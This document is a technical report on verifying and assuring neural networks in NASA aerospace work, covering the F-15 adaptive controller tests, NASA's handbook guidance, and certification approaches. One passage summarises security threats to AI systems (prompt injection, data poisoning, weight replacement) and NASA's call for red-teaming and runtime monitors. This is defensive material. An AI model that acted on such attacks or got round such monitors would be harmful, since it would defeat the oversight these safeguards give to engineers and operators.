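Here, *w* is the weight, *u* is the error, *b* is the input attached to the weight, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls the weight back toward zero so that it does not keep growing. The time step, *dt*, was 0.0125 seconds, or 80 adjustments a second. Suppose *w* = 1, *u* = 2, *b* = 0.5, *L* = 0.1 and *G* = 0.4. The weight then changes by −0.006 in one step, and if the error persisted, it would fall by nearly half in a second. (The numbers other than the time step are invented.)

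### Limits on the network's authority

The new networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers assumed it could fail and send a sudden, extreme command. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the protections they built around the computer.

The first protections restricted learning. Each weight had upper and lower limits, and a "dead zone" kept the networks from reacting to small errors. Engineers flew moderately aggressive maneuvers in a simulator with no failures and set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors they saw.

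The aircraft's main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, then checked that altitude, speed, angle of attack, acceleration and other quantities stayed within set limits. If any went outside its limits, the computers switched the networks off and returned to the conventional controls. This response was too slow for an extreme command. In one simulation, the computers disconnected the network at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

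The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which worked in four steps:

1. It placed a moving window around the network's command, within which the command could change as quickly as the controls allowed.
2. The window followed the command slowly, so the network could make a large correction gradually but not all at once.
3. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed it down, told the network to stop learning and started a timer.
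4. If the command stayed at the edge for too long (a tenth of a second in pitch), the computers returned to conventional control. They also did so at once if the command crossed a fixed outer limit.

In the same simulation, the limiter held the peak to about 2.3 g. The engineers also simulated an extreme command at every half second of a maneuver, so a 20-second maneuver needed 40 runs. They required further analysis before flying any condition where the predicted load on any part of the airframe exceeded 80 percent of its design limit.

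Larson and colleagues tested the system against written requirements, much as a project would test ordinary software. They ran the same test case on the original design, the code generated from it and the aircraft hardware, and compared the results. The project's own staff did this work, so it lacked the independence of a review by Fairmont. The staff could change gains and limits in configuration files without recompiling the program, which made corrections quicker but meant that more of the system's behavior depended on data.

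### Stability and confidence

The designers also used a type of proof named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers look for a function of the system's errors that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system runs, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. If they find one, the errors must shrink. For the F-15 networks, the proof guaranteed only that the errors and the weights would remain bounded. An aircraft can meet that condition and still rock from side to side in a way that a pilot finds hard to control.

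Another approach measured how much the network's output could be trusted at a given moment. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, calculated a confidence interval, or error bar, around the output during operation. A correction of 10 units with an error bar of 1 is useful, but with an error bar of 15, even its direction is uncertain. Such a tool could warn of trouble before the network sent an extreme command. The F-15's safety monitor used the behavior of the commands and the aircraft, not this tool, to determine when to disconnect the networks.

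### What the flights showed

For the main tests, the computer froze the left half of the F-15's horizontal tail. This halved the aircraft's response to a pitch command and made it roll as well. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report how two pilots rated the aircraft in 2006 on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. These are their scores for holding a precise position in formation:

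| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Practice can make such a test misleading, as Pilot A's first row shows. He gave the aircraft a 5 on his first flight, without the network, and a 3 with it. But he also gave it a 3 on a later flight without the network, because he had learned to fly with the failure. Pilot B's scores of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging.

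In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight in the pitch network, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. They replayed the case in a mathematical model with that weight set to zero, and the roll response looked normal again, although more of the unwanted pitching returned. A larger value for another weight would have solved the problem, but the roll errors fell inside the dead zone, a safeguard against learning too much, so the network never learned from them.

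Engineers could make this diagnosis because the pitch network had only seven weights, each with a known role. The designers had simplified the network partly to make it easier to analyze.

The networks performed better in later flights. The computer moved the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, in a way that made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how far the strength of the pitch control could fall before the aircraft became unstable. In the most severe case tested both ways, this margin was about 18 percent without the network and 44 percent with it.

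However, the network's weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test maneuver, and the changes reduced another safety margin, which the network could not measure. To analyze the aircraft, Bosworth had to treat the weights as fixed at their average during a maneuver. His results therefore describe a version of the controller that existed only briefly, and further flying could have produced a different one.

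The flights could not establish that the system would cope with real damage. The pilots rated it mainly at one speed and altitude, with failures the team had chosen and rehearsed. They could also switch off the experiment and return to flying a healthy aircraft, whereas the conventional controls would be a less reliable fallback after real damage. The conventional part of the new controller handled the simulated failures well enough that the networks' contribution was hard to isolate. The system also needed extensive tuning, which Bomben and colleagues said "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". NASA later tested improved versions on the same aircraft, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

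### What survives in present practice

The 2002 report's broad approach is still in use. *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum's chapter in a systems engineering reference work, treats the AI as one subsystem, keeps the ordinary definitions of verification and validation, and adds methods for the difficulties that AI brings. Developers also still freeze the weights of most networks before delivery.

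The floating limiter resembles modern runtime assurance, where a trusted monitor can take control away from a component that nobody has fully verified. Engineers have made less progress on verifying the learning itself. Deadrick still found no settled practice for this years after the F-15 flights.

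## NASA's current guidance on machine learning

NASA now has written guidance on machine learning, but none of it is binding. The guidance is in two topics of the agency's software handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203. Topic 7.25 is for the engineers who build software, and Topic 8.25 is for the assurance staff who check it.

The handbook's index, NASA's *Topics*, summarizes Topic 7.25 in one line: "AI is implemented in software and governed by software development processes." A team that trains a neural network therefore still has to write requirements, control versions and test the result. In Topic 8.25, NASA also tells managers that machine learning must satisfy all of the requirements in its software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2. This prevents teams from claiming an exemption for machine learning, but it doesn't tell engineers how to apply a rule written for code to a file of weights.

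### The scope of Topic 8.25

NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, the text of Topic 8.25, covers AI from development to retirement. It defines an AI system as software that uses data-driven models to produce predictions, classifications, generated content, recommendations or actions. This definition would include both the solar array camera's network and a commercial chatbot.

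The scope goes well beyond the small networks used in the F-15 flights. It includes large language models, systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a model, and "agentic" systems, which plan and take actions by operating other software. A hypothetical assistant for flight controllers could combine all three by searching the mission's procedures, using a language model to draft a sequence of commands, and sending the sequence to a scheduling program.

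### Ten areas of assurance work

NASA lists evaluation first. Before deployment, a project should set success criteria, assemble test cases and decide how people will judge answers when no single one is correct. The acceptance criteria may be probabilistic. For example, a project might accept the camera network if it recognizes 98 percent of pictures in which the array is not fully open, whereas a test of the arm-and-fire rule either passes or fails. NASA does not specify pass marks or a method for choosing them. After deployment, the project should use lighter monitoring to detect failures and loss of performance.

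Two of the areas concern data. Assurance staff should check that data is accurate, complete, consistent, up to date, relevant and representative of the conditions of use. They should also check that the project documents the source of each dataset. Such a record could have exposed the F-15's nozzle error if someone had compared it with the aircraft.

Projects should also set limits for two kinds of drift:

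- Data drift is a change in the inputs, and so a form of distribution shift. A camera lens that darkens with age would cause it.
- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs. If a redesigned array looks the same fully open as the old one did half open, the same picture now needs a different answer.

Crossing a limit should trigger retraining or a data refresh. NASA also warns about training on simulated data, because the network then approximates a simulation that is itself an approximation.

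The security area covers attacks that ordinary software doesn't face, such as corrupting the training data, replacing the weights, or hiding instructions in a document that a language model will read (prompt injection). NASA expects projects to attack their own systems (red-teaming) and to track each finding until someone resolves it. Projects should also sign model files cryptographically, which lets them confirm that a file is the one they approved but doesn't show that the network works.

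For safety, NASA asks for a safety case, monitoring during operation, and "circuit breakers" that intervene when the system violates a limit. The guidance also covers uncertainty. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies, so if the camera network has a confidence of 0.9 in its answers for 200 pictures, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the network is overconfident. When confidence is low, the system should offer several candidate answers, pass the case to a person, or decline to answer. NASA also suggests running a generative model several times and comparing the results, though a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

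Human oversight can take three forms. A person may approve each action, supervise and step in when necessary, or have no routine part in the decision. NASA wants the choice to depend on the risk, the speed of events and the system's autonomy, and it wants approval gates for agents. Projects should also measure how well the oversight works, for example by how often people override the system. That rate is hard to interpret by itself, because operators who override one recommendation in 500 may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking its recommendations.

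The remaining three areas are architecture, traceability and continuous change. Projects should build systems from modules so they can replace a model or return to an earlier version. They should keep every version of the models, data, prompts and test sets, and record why they chose each configuration. They should also budget for retraining and for changes by outside suppliers. If a company updates the language model behind the flight controllers' assistant, the assistant may answer the same question differently even though nobody at NASA changed anything.

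### Weak points in the text

Most of this advice is sensible, but the page needs editing. It has no references, so readers can't check which research supports a recommendation. One list of five management expectations appears twice in a row. A long catalogue of complexity metrics for generative AI lists GPT-4 as having 96 layers, although OpenAI has not published the model's design. In the same catalogue, NASA confuses the number of calculations a model needs with the number a computer performs per second.

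NASA has used AI to write parts of the handbook. In a May 2026 article, NASA (2026) reported that AI had helped produce the handbook's guidance on requirements specifications and test plans. NASA also logs when staff added "AI raw content" to the handbook, and the log gives dates in 2025 for more than 100 pages. It has no dates for Topics 7.25 and 8.25, so it is not evidence that AI wrote either of them.

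The May article sets rules for projects that use AI in this way. Qualified engineers and assurance staff must review and approve what the AI produces, and each output should cite the official text it relies on. Projects should also record versions, reviewers and reasons so the material can serve as audit evidence.

### The six minimum documents

NASA lists six documents that a project should produce and maintain. The last column below gives hypothetical contents of each for the solar array camera.

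| Document | Purpose | Possible entry for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| AI suitability assessment | Explains why AI suits the problem and how much error is tolerable | Why a simple switch on the hinge would not be enough |
| Evaluation plan and benchmarks | Sets tests for the laboratory and for operation | The required accuracy on pictures of a half-open array |
| Data provenance and quality reports | Record the source and limits of the data | Which pictures came from a simulator and which from orbit |
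| AI safety case | Covers hazards, mitigations and operating conditions | The danger of firing an engine before the array locks |
| Security threat model and red-team findings | Describe possible attacks and the results of trying them | An attempt to replace the weights during an upload |
| Architecture contracts and substitution plan | Define interfaces and how to replace a model | Steps for restoring the previous weights |

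The suitability assessment may be the most useful of the six because it can rule out AI before a project starts using it. NASA tells managers to use machine learning only when programmers cannot write deterministic rules or when the problem is inherently statistical. A simpler device, such as a hinge switch, is easier to verify than a neural network. The assessment also draws on the "Map" part of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In that part, developers describe a system's context and risks.

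A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NASA's version should document the hazards, the measures against them, the operating conditions and the remaining risk. The hazards NASA names include false statements by a language model, unsafe use of tools and failures caused by drift. Officials should review the case at key decision points.

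Suppose that firing the spacecraft's engine would tear off a half-open array. The project lets the engine fire only if the camera network and a hinge switch both report that the array is open. In tests with the array half open, the network is wrong once in 100 pictures and the switch once in 1,000 trials. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both occur together is:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

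(The numbers are invented.) The calculation fails if one cause can produce both errors. For example, ice might jam the switch and create glare that confuses the network. A list of hazards and mitigations could include both sensors without exposing this weakness, but a good argument would have to justify the claim that the sensors fail independently.

NASA doesn't specify how to structure a safety case's argument or how much evidence is enough, so two projects could submit cases of very different quality. It also doesn't explicitly require a new safety case when the model changes. If engineers retrain the network between decision points, the approved argument may describe a network that is no longer in use. The Artemis reviewers' assurance cases for ordinary software offer a template for the structure, but they don't show what evidence a network needs.

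### "Should" and "shall"

Unlike the assurance standard, the handbook does not impose requirements. NASA describes it as "not a requirements document, only an informational document". The standard uses "shall" for mandatory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. Topic 8.25 of the handbook contains a "policy statement" and a section headed "assurance requirements", but its guidance to projects uses "should" and sometimes "must", which the standard does not define as a word for requirements.

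A project can therefore ignore the six documents without breaking a rule, but SWE-022, which appears in NASA's *Software Assurance*, still requires the project manager to plan and carry out assurance according to the standard. Many recommendations in Topic 8.25 also refer to binding requirements that still apply, such as those for testing and security assessment. A project can make the other recommendations binding by writing them into its own requirements or a supplier's contract.

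NASA's binding requirements and its handbook advice sometimes conflict. *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* explains a binding rule that tests of safety-critical software must achieve 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In Topic 8.25 of the handbook, NASA tells managers that traditional code coverage does not apply to neural networks and that they should instead show that each component of a network affects its output. Handbook advice cannot override a requirement, so a project that falls short of 100 percent still needs a technical authority to approve the exception.

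In practice, a project may not need one. The code that runs a network contains few decisions, and a handful of pictures might exercise all of them. The project would then comply with the rule but learn almost nothing about the network's behavior, so researchers have proposed replacement measures.

Hazard analysis has a similar gap, because the list of software causes in Appendix A of the standard leaves out training data and distribution shift. The list includes input values outside the permitted range, but distribution shift can occur entirely within that range. For example, every pixel in a picture from orbit may have a valid brightness even though the picture contains a shadow unlike any in the network's training data. The entry "bad configuration data" could include a faulty weights file, but it would not naturally lead an analyst to ask how the developers chose their training pictures.

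The considerations in the appendix are not a complete list, so analysts can add other causes. Topic 8.25 contains several, but analysts would have to know to look there.

### Safety-critical use

Much of NASA's machine learning raises no question of safety-critical software. NASA describes Earth science projects that use it to identify marine debris, measure the thickness of clouds and spot wildfire smoke. The position is less clear for software that can cause a hazard or has to prevent one. Topic 8.25 contains three statements about it:

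- Until agency policy changes, projects should limit AI to uses that are not safety-critical, unless "the appropriate authority" approves a documented AI safety case and risk controls.
- No provable means yet exists to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles, so projects must maintain human oversight and independent verification.
- Projects can use AI as safety-critical code, but they need to develop and vet a plan for its development, training and testing. They must also be able to explain why they are using AI and whether it will act without other checks.

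The general limit on safety-critical use is consistent with the lack of a certification method. An official can approve a safety case without a method for certifying every network, because the approval accepts the risk of only one system under stated conditions. NASA makes similar judgments whenever it grants an exception to its rules for ordinary software.

*Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, a 2025 presentation from NASA's Langley Research Center, attributes high development costs and slow adoption to the lack of an accepted method, and warns that the consequences for safety could be catastrophic.

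The permission to use AI as safety-critical code is harder to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. It does not mention a safety case or an approving authority, and read alone, it would let a project vet its own plan. The most sensible reading is that a project needs a vetted plan, among other things, before it can ask for the exception. NASA should state this, because a manager under pressure could quote the permission without the conditions, which appear much earlier on the page.

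NASA's binding rules limit such a manager's discretion, because the technical authorities for engineering and safety, not the project, jointly decide whether software is safety-critical. The camera network may fall outside the definition if engineers use its output only as additional advice. If the spacecraft relies on that output before firing an engine, the network is safety-critical, and the project must meet the rules for safe states, hazardous commands and testing.

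However, none of those rules requires an AI safety case, the most important condition in NASA's position. NASA still only recommends one, so a project could meet every "shall" in both documents and fly a safety-critical neural network without it.

The next revision of the engineering directive, NPR 7150.2E, could change that. The May 2026 article mentions a "forward plan" for the revision but does not indicate whether it will include requirements for machine learning.

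### Whether deployed AI keeps learning

In February 2026, NASA's safety office published *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems*, a short article that covers much of the same ground as Topic 8.25. It describes AI systems as "not static" and states that they continue to learn from new data after deployment. It therefore calls for continuous testing.

That description fits the F-15 networks that learned in flight, but not most of the networks that engineers are now trying to certify. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, who have proposed evidence for approving neural networks in aircraft, concentrate on networks with fixed weights. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, likewise reports that the first certification efforts focus on "frozen" models.

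A frozen network can still lose accuracy when the world around it changes, as with the darkening camera lens. Testers can monitor its inputs and repeat their tests whenever engineers release new weights. A network that keeps learning also needs protections like those on the F-15.

NASA describes AI in general as probabilistic, but for a frozen network like the camera's, the uncertainty is about which pictures it will receive and how many it will get wrong. Many language models have a second source of uncertainty. They choose randomly among likely words, so the same prompt can produce different answers even when the weights are fixed.

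Topic 8.25 covers retraining and model updates better than the article does, because it treats them as changes that a project should plan, record and be able to reverse. A project team that reads only the article might prepare for a network that modifies itself and pay too little attention to the more common case of a supplier replacing one fixed model with another.

### Ethical principles and the definition of AI

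NASA's broadest statement on AI is its 2021 framework for the ethical use of AI, which is older than either text. Under its six principles, AI should be (1) fair, (2) explainable and transparent, (3) accountable, (4) secure and safe, (5) human-centered and beneficial to society, and (6) scientifically and technically robust. These principles give projects goals but no pass-or-fail tests.

Topic 8.25 turns some of the goals into tasks, such as checking data for bias. Explainability remains difficult. NASA tells managers that it is required and suggests tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an output. For the array camera, a map could reveal that the network was relying on the background instead of the hinge, but it could not show that the network would be right about the next picture.

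NASA OIG (2023), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found that AI standards were "in their infancy" across the federal government. The auditors also wanted NASA to use a single definition of AI in its ethics framework and other documents. The definition determines which projects have to follow the guidance. The definition in Topic 8.25 is based on data-driven models, so it would exclude a planning program that uses only human-written rules, which many engineers would also call AI.

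### European and aviation counterparts

Europe's space sector has its own *Machine learning handbook* (2024), numbered ECSS-E-HB-40-02A. It comes from ECSS, through which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations develop common standards. An ECSS working group wrote the handbook, and ECSS's technical authority approved it in November 2024. It supports the European standards but is not one of them, so its legal weight is similar to that of NASA's handbook.

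ECSS takes a wider view of AI that includes systems based on explicit rules, and it advises on combining them with machine learning and ordinary code. It describes designs such as a "safety cage", in which conventional software surrounds a learned component and restricts what it can do. ECSS counted more than 300 European studies of AI in space but acknowledged that space agencies had not yet finalized a standard for qualifying AI. NASA is therefore not unusual in lacking a certification method.

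SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for building and approving aircraft products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in early 2025. As an "aerospace recommended practice" (ARP), it would not become law just by being published. But regulators could accept it as a way for manufacturers to show that an aircraft meets legal requirements, as they already do with the industry's standard for ordinary flight software. That would give it more weight than Topic 8.25, because following Topic 8.25 does not entitle a project to approval.

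## Requirements and traceability for learned behavior

Paragraph 4.4.2.39 of NASA's assurance standard requires independent verifiers to compare code with requirements, which helps them find behavior that nobody asked for. NASA explains in a note that the comparison gives evidence that the system contains only the specified requirements and components.

Traceability works for ordinary code because a reviewer can divide the code into pieces and question any piece that no requirement explains. But if the camera network mistakes a pattern of glare for an open array, the error comes from many weights acting together. The same weights also produce correct answers, so the reviewer has no separate piece to question or delete.

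Aviation regulators face the same difficulty. In slides for an advisory committee, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) noted that machine learning may lack clear links between requirements and data, and between the parts of an algorithm and its outputs.

### What counts as a specification

Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, attributes the problem to the lack of an "actionable specification". Goodloe, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, uses the term for requirements that engineers have refined into a precise statement of what a system must do. He defines correctness in terms of a system *S*, a starting condition *ψ* and a required result *φ*:

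if *ψ* is true and *S* runs, then *S* finishes in a state where *φ* is true

For the solar array, *ψ* could be that the software starts in its safe state, and *φ* could be that the inhibit is off only if an arm command and then a fire command arrived within four cycles. The software has failed whenever *φ* is false at the end. Testers can work out the expected result of any test from these conditions.

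Developers of a neural network often have no *φ* and supply examples instead. In Goodloe's words, "the data is the algorithm". His example is a program that identifies birds in pictures. Its developers may have many gigabytes of labeled pictures, but they can't write down what distinguishes a picture of a hummingbird from one of a cardinal. A field guide wouldn't help much, because a phrase such as "long bill" would need its own definition in pixels.

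Some learned components have actionable specifications. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, recommends turns, climbs and descents. Engineers know how to build such a system conventionally, so they can specify what a neural network must do in the same job. Goodloe expects the hardest cases to be in perception, where engineers turn to machine learning because they have no effective conventional method.

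Even for perception, engineers can specify a few properties exactly. One is that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label. This requirement does not ensure that labels are correct, because a network that labels every picture "cardinal" also meets it.

Goodloe recommends that engineers concentrate on systems for which they have actionable specifications. This advice is safe, but following it strictly would rule out many of the most valuable uses of machine learning. He allows a partial workaround, in which engineers specify the safe behavior of the larger system. For example, they may be unable to define a correct label for a picture but can require an aircraft to stay inside a mapped boundary.

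He also sees promise in topological data analysis, a branch of mathematics used to find lasting features in the shape of a dataset. If a network had to preserve those features, they could serve as a specification. This is still basic research. In January 2025, *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* listed among its open questions whether anyone can extract an actionable specification from a dataset.

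### The Ames approach

By contrast, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) accepts that traceability will be incomplete and lists other evidence that developers should provide. The 14 researchers, all at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote it for the FAA and aviation standards groups, so its recommendations don't bind NASA's own projects. It concentrates on networks that engineers train on labeled data and then freeze.

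A learning-enabled component consists of a trained model and the software around it. The developer must support the claims that the component contributes correctly to what the aircraft is supposed to do and that it does not cause or contribute to a failure that could harm people.

The first claim depends on the functional intent, which is the purpose behind the requirements. Suppose a network has to locate a runway in a camera image to within five pixels. The intent is for the aircraft to land on the runway. If five pixels correspond to 40 meters on the ground, the network can meet the requirement and the aircraft can still miss the runway. Developers therefore have to validate the requirement before they use it to judge the network.

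They must also define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, by listing parameters such as visibility or altitude and the permitted values of each. In one example, engineers trained a network to keep an aircraft on a runway's centerline using only pictures taken at 9 a.m. Its performance fell sharply after about 2 p.m., when the light and shadows were different. A domain that listed the time of day would have exposed the lack of afternoon pictures before anyone ran the network.

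Agogino and colleagues suggest a cross-check in which every requirement for the component refers to at least one parameter, and every parameter appears in at least one requirement. This restores part of the traceability of ordinary software, although it links requirements to operating conditions rather than to parts of the network. Developers also need to pay special attention to the limits of the domain, such as the lowest permitted sun combined with the worst permitted visibility. The software around the model should filter out inputs outside the domain.

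### Required properties of data and models

The developers' data should have several properties:

- It is representative if conditions appear in the same proportions as in the intended environment.
- It is relevant if it relates to the component's purpose and its environment.
- It is complete if it sufficiently covers the domain, including valid combinations of parameters.
- It is accurate if the measurements and labels are close to the truth.
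- It is balanced if each possible answer has about the same number of examples.

These properties can conflict. If only 2 percent of the ground at a landing site is hazardous, a representative dataset has few hazards, and a network could be right 98 percent of the time by labeling everything safe. Developers can add hazards until the two classes are equal, but the data no longer represents the site. Agogino and colleagues accept this bias for classification problems because it helps keep a network from ignoring the rarer class.

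The model needs two properties of its own. One is generalizability, the ability to perform as required on new inputs from the domain. Developers assess it through the generalization gap, which in terms of error is:

generalization gap = error in use − error on the training data

Developers can't know a network's error in use before deployment, so they estimate it from the error on test data. In an invented example, a network gets 0.4 percent of its training pictures and 0.9 percent of its test pictures wrong, so the estimated gap between training error and error in use is 0.5 percentage points. The estimate is misleading if the test data shares a flaw with the training data, as it would have if the centerline network's test pictures had been taken at 9 a.m., like its training pictures.

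The other property is robustness, which means that the intended behavior continues when the input varies within stated limits. Developers must also state where a small change in the input should change the output. For example, a detector with a height limit of 30 centimeters should give different answers for a 29-centimeter rock and a 31-centimeter one.

### Evidence at each stage

Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a product of development, such as a dataset or test report, together with a factual statement that others can verify. A file of test results counts as evidence only if the developer also states what the results establish, for example that the error rate stayed below the required limit.

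| Stage | Main evidence due |
|---|---|
| Operating context and requirements | A validated domain with its parameters and permitted values; performance limits that follow from safety targets; checks that the requirements are complete and consistent |
| Data management | Requirements for the data; checks of labels and coverage; separate training, validation and test sets that trace back to the original collection |
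| Model development | Reasons for choosing the model and the measures of performance; test results; confirmation that training never used the test data |
| Implementation | Results showing that the version for the aircraft's computer performs as well as the trained model did |
| Integration | Tests showing that the component still serves its purpose inside the larger system |

Much of the work before and after training follows ordinary practice: engineers derive the component's requirements from the aircraft's, and they test the finished program on its target hardware. The process differs in between, where data replaces detailed requirements. If the inputs are measurements such as air temperature and airspeed, developers can still trace each one to a parameter of the domain. For camera images, Agogino and colleagues call traceability a known gap. They suggest that researchers might narrow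 it by finding patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts in the requirements, such as a runway.

### What the Ames report leaves out

The report's main omission is a standard for how much evidence is enough. A developer could produce every item in the table with 500 test pictures or with 50,000, and the report gives no basis for choosing between them. It also gives no method for assessing a component's criticality. NASA's classes and safety criteria determine how many rules apply to ordinary software, but the Ames list has no equivalent scale.

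Agogino and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Their list of evidence is not comprehensive, and they leave the reasoning that connects each item to a safety claim mostly implicit. They had tried many of the methods on real examples but had not applied the whole set to one aircraft system. They also excluded reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and gave little attention to configuration management.

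They planned to address the amount of evidence and criticality in a revision. Morris and Brat (2025) gave a presentation in April 2025 at a closing meeting for NASA's research effort on assuring autonomy. *WG-114*, the web page of the EUROCAE working group responsible for ED-324, lists that standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting information and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

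### Turning a sentence into logic

Where engineers can write a precise requirement, they can use NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). They write the requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETISH, and FRET translates it into mathematical logic. This helps them avoid the ambiguity common in ordinary English without having to write the logic themselves, which is hard to do correctly.

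One of Agogino and colleagues' examples concerns a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and one output, *z*. Engineers have a set of known correct values, which they write as *xt*, *yt* and *zt*. When the inputs match the known values, the output must be within 0.01 of the correct answer. In FRETISH, this becomes:

Whenever (x = xt & y = yt) NN shall immediately satisfy absReal(zt − z) <= 0.01

| Field | Text in the example | Meaning |
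|---|---|---|
| Condition | Whenever (x = xt & y = yt) | When both inputs match the known values |
| Component | NN | The neural network |
| Timing | immediately | At the same moment |
| Response | satisfy absReal(zt − z) <= 0.01 | The size of the error is at most 0.01 |

A sentence can also have a scope, which limits when it applies, and a probability. FRET translates the example into this formula, with vertical bars here in place of "absReal":

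G((*x* = *xt* ∧ *y* = *yt*) ⇒ |*zt* − *z*| ≤ 0.01)

G stands for "globally" and means that the rest of the formula must hold at every moment. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". If the correct output for a pair of inputs is 0.500, an output of 0.507 passes and one of 0.515 fails. If the inputs match none of the known values, the left side is false and the formula is true whatever the network does. The requirement is exact, but it constrains the network only for inputs whose correct outputs are already known.

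FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realizable, meaning that for any input the environment may supply, some output satisfies all of them. Suppose one requirement is to flag every rock and another is to raise no more than ten flags per picture. No output can satisfy both when a picture contains more than ten rocks. As of the 2024 report, FRET could make this check only for requirements without probabilities.

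A precisely worded requirement can still be wrong. In another of the report's examples, the English requirement is that the aircraft should very rarely turn more than 35 degrees off course. The FRETISH version limits the probability that the heading error is 35 degrees *or less*, which reverses the meaning. This version follows the rules of FRETISH, so a translation into logic would preserve the mistake. FRET's explanations and simulations let engineers see what a requirement means, but someone still has to compare that meaning with the original intent.

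Requirements translated by FRET can serve as input for proof and monitoring tools. FRET helps less with data requirements. Agogino and colleagues found that requirements such as adequate coverage of lighting, weather and terrain usually can't be written as formal properties.

### A rock detector for a lander

NASA has developed software that detects landing hazards on the Moon without machine learning. *Hazard Detection Software for Lunar Landing*, by Huertas, Johnson and colleagues, describes a system that had to detect hazards at least 30 centimeters tall and slopes of 5 degrees or more. It used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to map surface elevation, then calculated slope and roughness from the map by fixed rules. Limits vary between landers. According to NASA's *Enabling landers to autonomously identify the safest sites to touch down*, Astrobotic designed its lidar system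 to detect hazards as small as 15 centimeters and slopes greater than 10 degrees.

A camera is smaller and lighter than a lidar and needs less power, but a picture doesn't contain height directly. Engineers could try to infer it from shadows. On flat ground:

shadow length = rock height ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

A 30-centimeter rock casts a shadow 1.7 meters long when the sun is at 10 degrees, but only 30 centimeters when it is at 45 degrees. A slope also changes the shadow's length, a neighboring rock may hide part of the shadow, and a small crater also produces a dark patch. Engineers could add a rule for each complication, but they would never finish the list, so they might train a network instead.

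Their requirement is easy to put into logic:

G(rock height ≥ 0.3 m ⇒ flagged)

"Rock height" is not one of the network's inputs. Testers can measure it on a surveyed site and use the formula to grade the network's answers, but a reviewer can't trace it to the network's weights.

The requirement also needs more detail. A detector that flagged the whole surface would satisfy it and leave the lander with nowhere to land, so engineers must limit false alarms too. "Every rock" is an impossible standard for a statistical component, so they need a permitted miss rate. Suppose that no landing spot has more than five dangerous rocks and the project accepts a 0.5 percent chance of missing any of them. A limit of 0.1 percent for each rock is enough, because the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

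5 × 0.1 percent = 0.5 percent

This holds even if one shadow hides several rocks and the misses are related. The table gives the rest of a possible specification. (Apart from the height and slope limits, the numbers are invented.)

| Part of the task | Can engineers write it down? | Possible specification |
|---|---|---|
| Size of hazard | Yes | Rocks at least 30 cm tall |
| Miss rate | Yes | At most 0.1 percent for each rock |
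| False alarms | Yes | At most 5 percent of safe ground |
| Lighting | Yes | Sun between 10 and 45 degrees above the horizon |
| Slope | Yes | Ground sloping less than 5 degrees; steeper ground is itself a hazard |
| Camera position | Yes | Altitude of 100 to 500 meters, looking within 20 degrees of straight down |
| What a rock looks like in pixels | No | Labeled pictures |

Data has to fill the last row, and a study of landings on asteroids shows how. *Deep Monocular Hazard Detection for Safe Small Body Landing* (Driver, Tomita and colleagues, 2023) used 770 pictures of the asteroid Bennu from NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, along with existing detailed elevation maps of the places in them. For each point, a program simulated a small lander resting on four footpads in every orientation and calculated the worst slope and roughness. It compared these with limits of 30 degrees and 3.5 centimeters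 and labeled the matching pixel safe or unsafe. The network then learned to predict the labels from a picture alone.

A reviewer can therefore trace any pixel labeled unsafe back to the written rule and recover the slope, the roughness and the limit. This traceability does not extend to the weights learned from those labels. Driver and colleagues also recorded the viewing angle, the distance, the ground covered by each pixel and the share of each picture free of shadow, which could serve as parameters of an operational design domain.

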